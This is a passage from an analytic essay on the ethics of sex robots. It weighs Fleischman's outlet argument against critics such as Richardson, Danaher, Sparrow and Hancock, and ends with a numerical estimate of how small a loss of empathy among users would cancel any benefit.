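Danaher's last objection was that robots might be an "ethically sub-optimal solution", because it would be better if dangerous men stopped wanting to hurt people, or if someone stopped them. As a utilitarian, Fleischman judges actions by their effects on wellbeing. She could therefore accept this objection and still favour robots if they prevented suffering that no available alternative would, which is also the reasoning behind needle exchanges.

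But good evidence shows that needle exchanges reduce infections, and there is no comparable evidence for robots. If the treatment made a man more dangerous, the people he attacked would suffer for the mistake. A court might also accept a robot in place of therapy or supervision that works better.

Devlin suggests a safer version in Goldsmiths' *In defence of sex machines*. She notes that researchers have proposed virtual reality for treating sex offenders and thinks sex robots might help develop that approach, subject to ethical considerations. A therapist who used a robot in supervised sessions could stop if the patient got worse, and the treatment would not have to rely on satiating the patient.

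### The case against making them at all

Kathleen Richardson, a professor at De Montfort University, objects to sex robots even if their owners never attack anyone. She launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots with Erik Billing in September 2015. Her main target was David Levy, whose 2007 book *Love and Sex with Robots* took prostitution as a model for sex between people and machines. Richardson argues that a man who buys sex learns to treat the seller as a thing whose feelings don't matter. In her view, because a robot really is a thing, a relationship with one preserves this lack of empathy and makes it seem normal. According to Danaher's *Building better sex robots*, she expects robots to increase men's desire for this kind of sex instead of satisfying it.

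In Nordic Model Now's *What's the problem with sex dolls?*, Richardson disputes the claim that dolls reduce harm by providing an outlet. She says there is no evidence that they have reduced prostitution or the sexual exploitation of children, and that they have simply opened a new market. She adds that dolls do "cultural harm" by reinforcing the idea that women are objects, even when no particular woman suffers directly. This is her strongest point against the studies of doll owners, because comparing owners with non-owners would miss a harm that affected both groups. But cultural harm is very hard to test, and Richardson herself put sales at around 400 dolls a year, which seems too few to change a culture already full of pornography.

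Danaher's chapter also covers two critics of sex robots. The lawyer Sinziana Gutiu objects that a robot which always consents removes any need for communication, respect or compromise. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to robots that act out a refusal, because making them expresses disrespect for women whatever their users later do. These arguments create a dilemma for Fleischman's treatment, because a man who is aroused by coercion would get little from a robot that always consents, while one that acts out a refusal might satisfy him, but only by letting him rehearse a rape.

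Eleanor Hancock once worked with Richardson's campaign but later rejected its comparison of sex robots with prostitution. Hancock (2020) writes in *Should society accept sex robots?* that she did see clients without empathy in her early research with women who sold sex on the street. When she studied women who worked indoors through agencies, their experiences were very different. She also points to doll owners who treat their dolls tenderly. This evidence weakens Richardson's analogy, though the hostility that Dolan describes among some owners suggests that tenderness towards a doll need not extend to women.

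Devlin shares some of Richardson's misgivings about sexist design but sees them as a reason to shape the technology while it is still new. Danaher agrees, and takes feminist pornography as his model. He would change what the robots look like and do, who makes them, and the setting in which people use them. These changes would address the complaint that robots all imitate porn stars, but they would help less with dangerous men, who may not want a robot designed to teach respect.

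### Whether evolved psychology answers the critics

The last heading in the show notes is a question about whether ethical objectors to sex robots underestimate the constraints of our evolved psychology. Fleischman presumably thinks they do, and this is a good reply to some of their predictions. Richardson expects that sexuality would flourish within close relationships if society abolished commercial sex. But if many men have an evolved taste for sex that requires little of them, abolition would leave that taste in place. Danaher's plan faces a similar difficulty, because robots with more realistic bodies might not sell. Harper and colleagues note that the body shapes of popular dolls match features that men find attractive across a range of cultures.

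Sparrow objects on moral grounds that some robots express disrespect for women, and this objection would stand even if the desire for them were wholly evolved. Evolved limits would excuse people only from doing what they cannot do, and nearly all men already go without buying a sex robot. Fleischman could reply that a ban does no good if men then do something worse, but this repeats the claim that robots provide an outlet, which needs evidence about what men would do without them.

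### The warning of 2020

In Rivers, two years after the podcast, Fleischman sounded much closer to the critics. She made her point about mismatch and also called AI dolls an "existential risk". Among effective altruists, whose movement she has promoted, the phrase usually means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential. The University of Portsmouth's summary of her comments describes a narrower concern, that the dolls could dangerously affect how people understand empathy.

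Fleischman's reasoning is probably that people learn to notice what others feel partly because their partners have needs and can leave, so someone whose partner is a machine gets less practice. Richardson also worries about empathy, but she blames men's treatment of women as commodities, while Fleischman blames minds that evolved before such machines existed.

Fleischman can consistently hold both this claim and the outlet claim if they apply to different people. A man who already has little empathy has little of it to lose, and a robot might keep him away from victims. The danger would come from everyone else's use of robots. She could then support robots as a restricted treatment and oppose their general sale, but in her first argument she predicts that ordinary men will buy them.

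If anyone could buy a sex robot, even a slight loss of empathy among users could cancel the benefit. Suppose 100 men in 10,000 are dangerous, 20 of them would commit an assault, and robots reduce that number to 15. If robots also led one in every 2,000 of the other 9,900 men to commit an assault, the roughly five additional assaults would offset the reduction. A survey of 158 doll owners could not detect a change that small.
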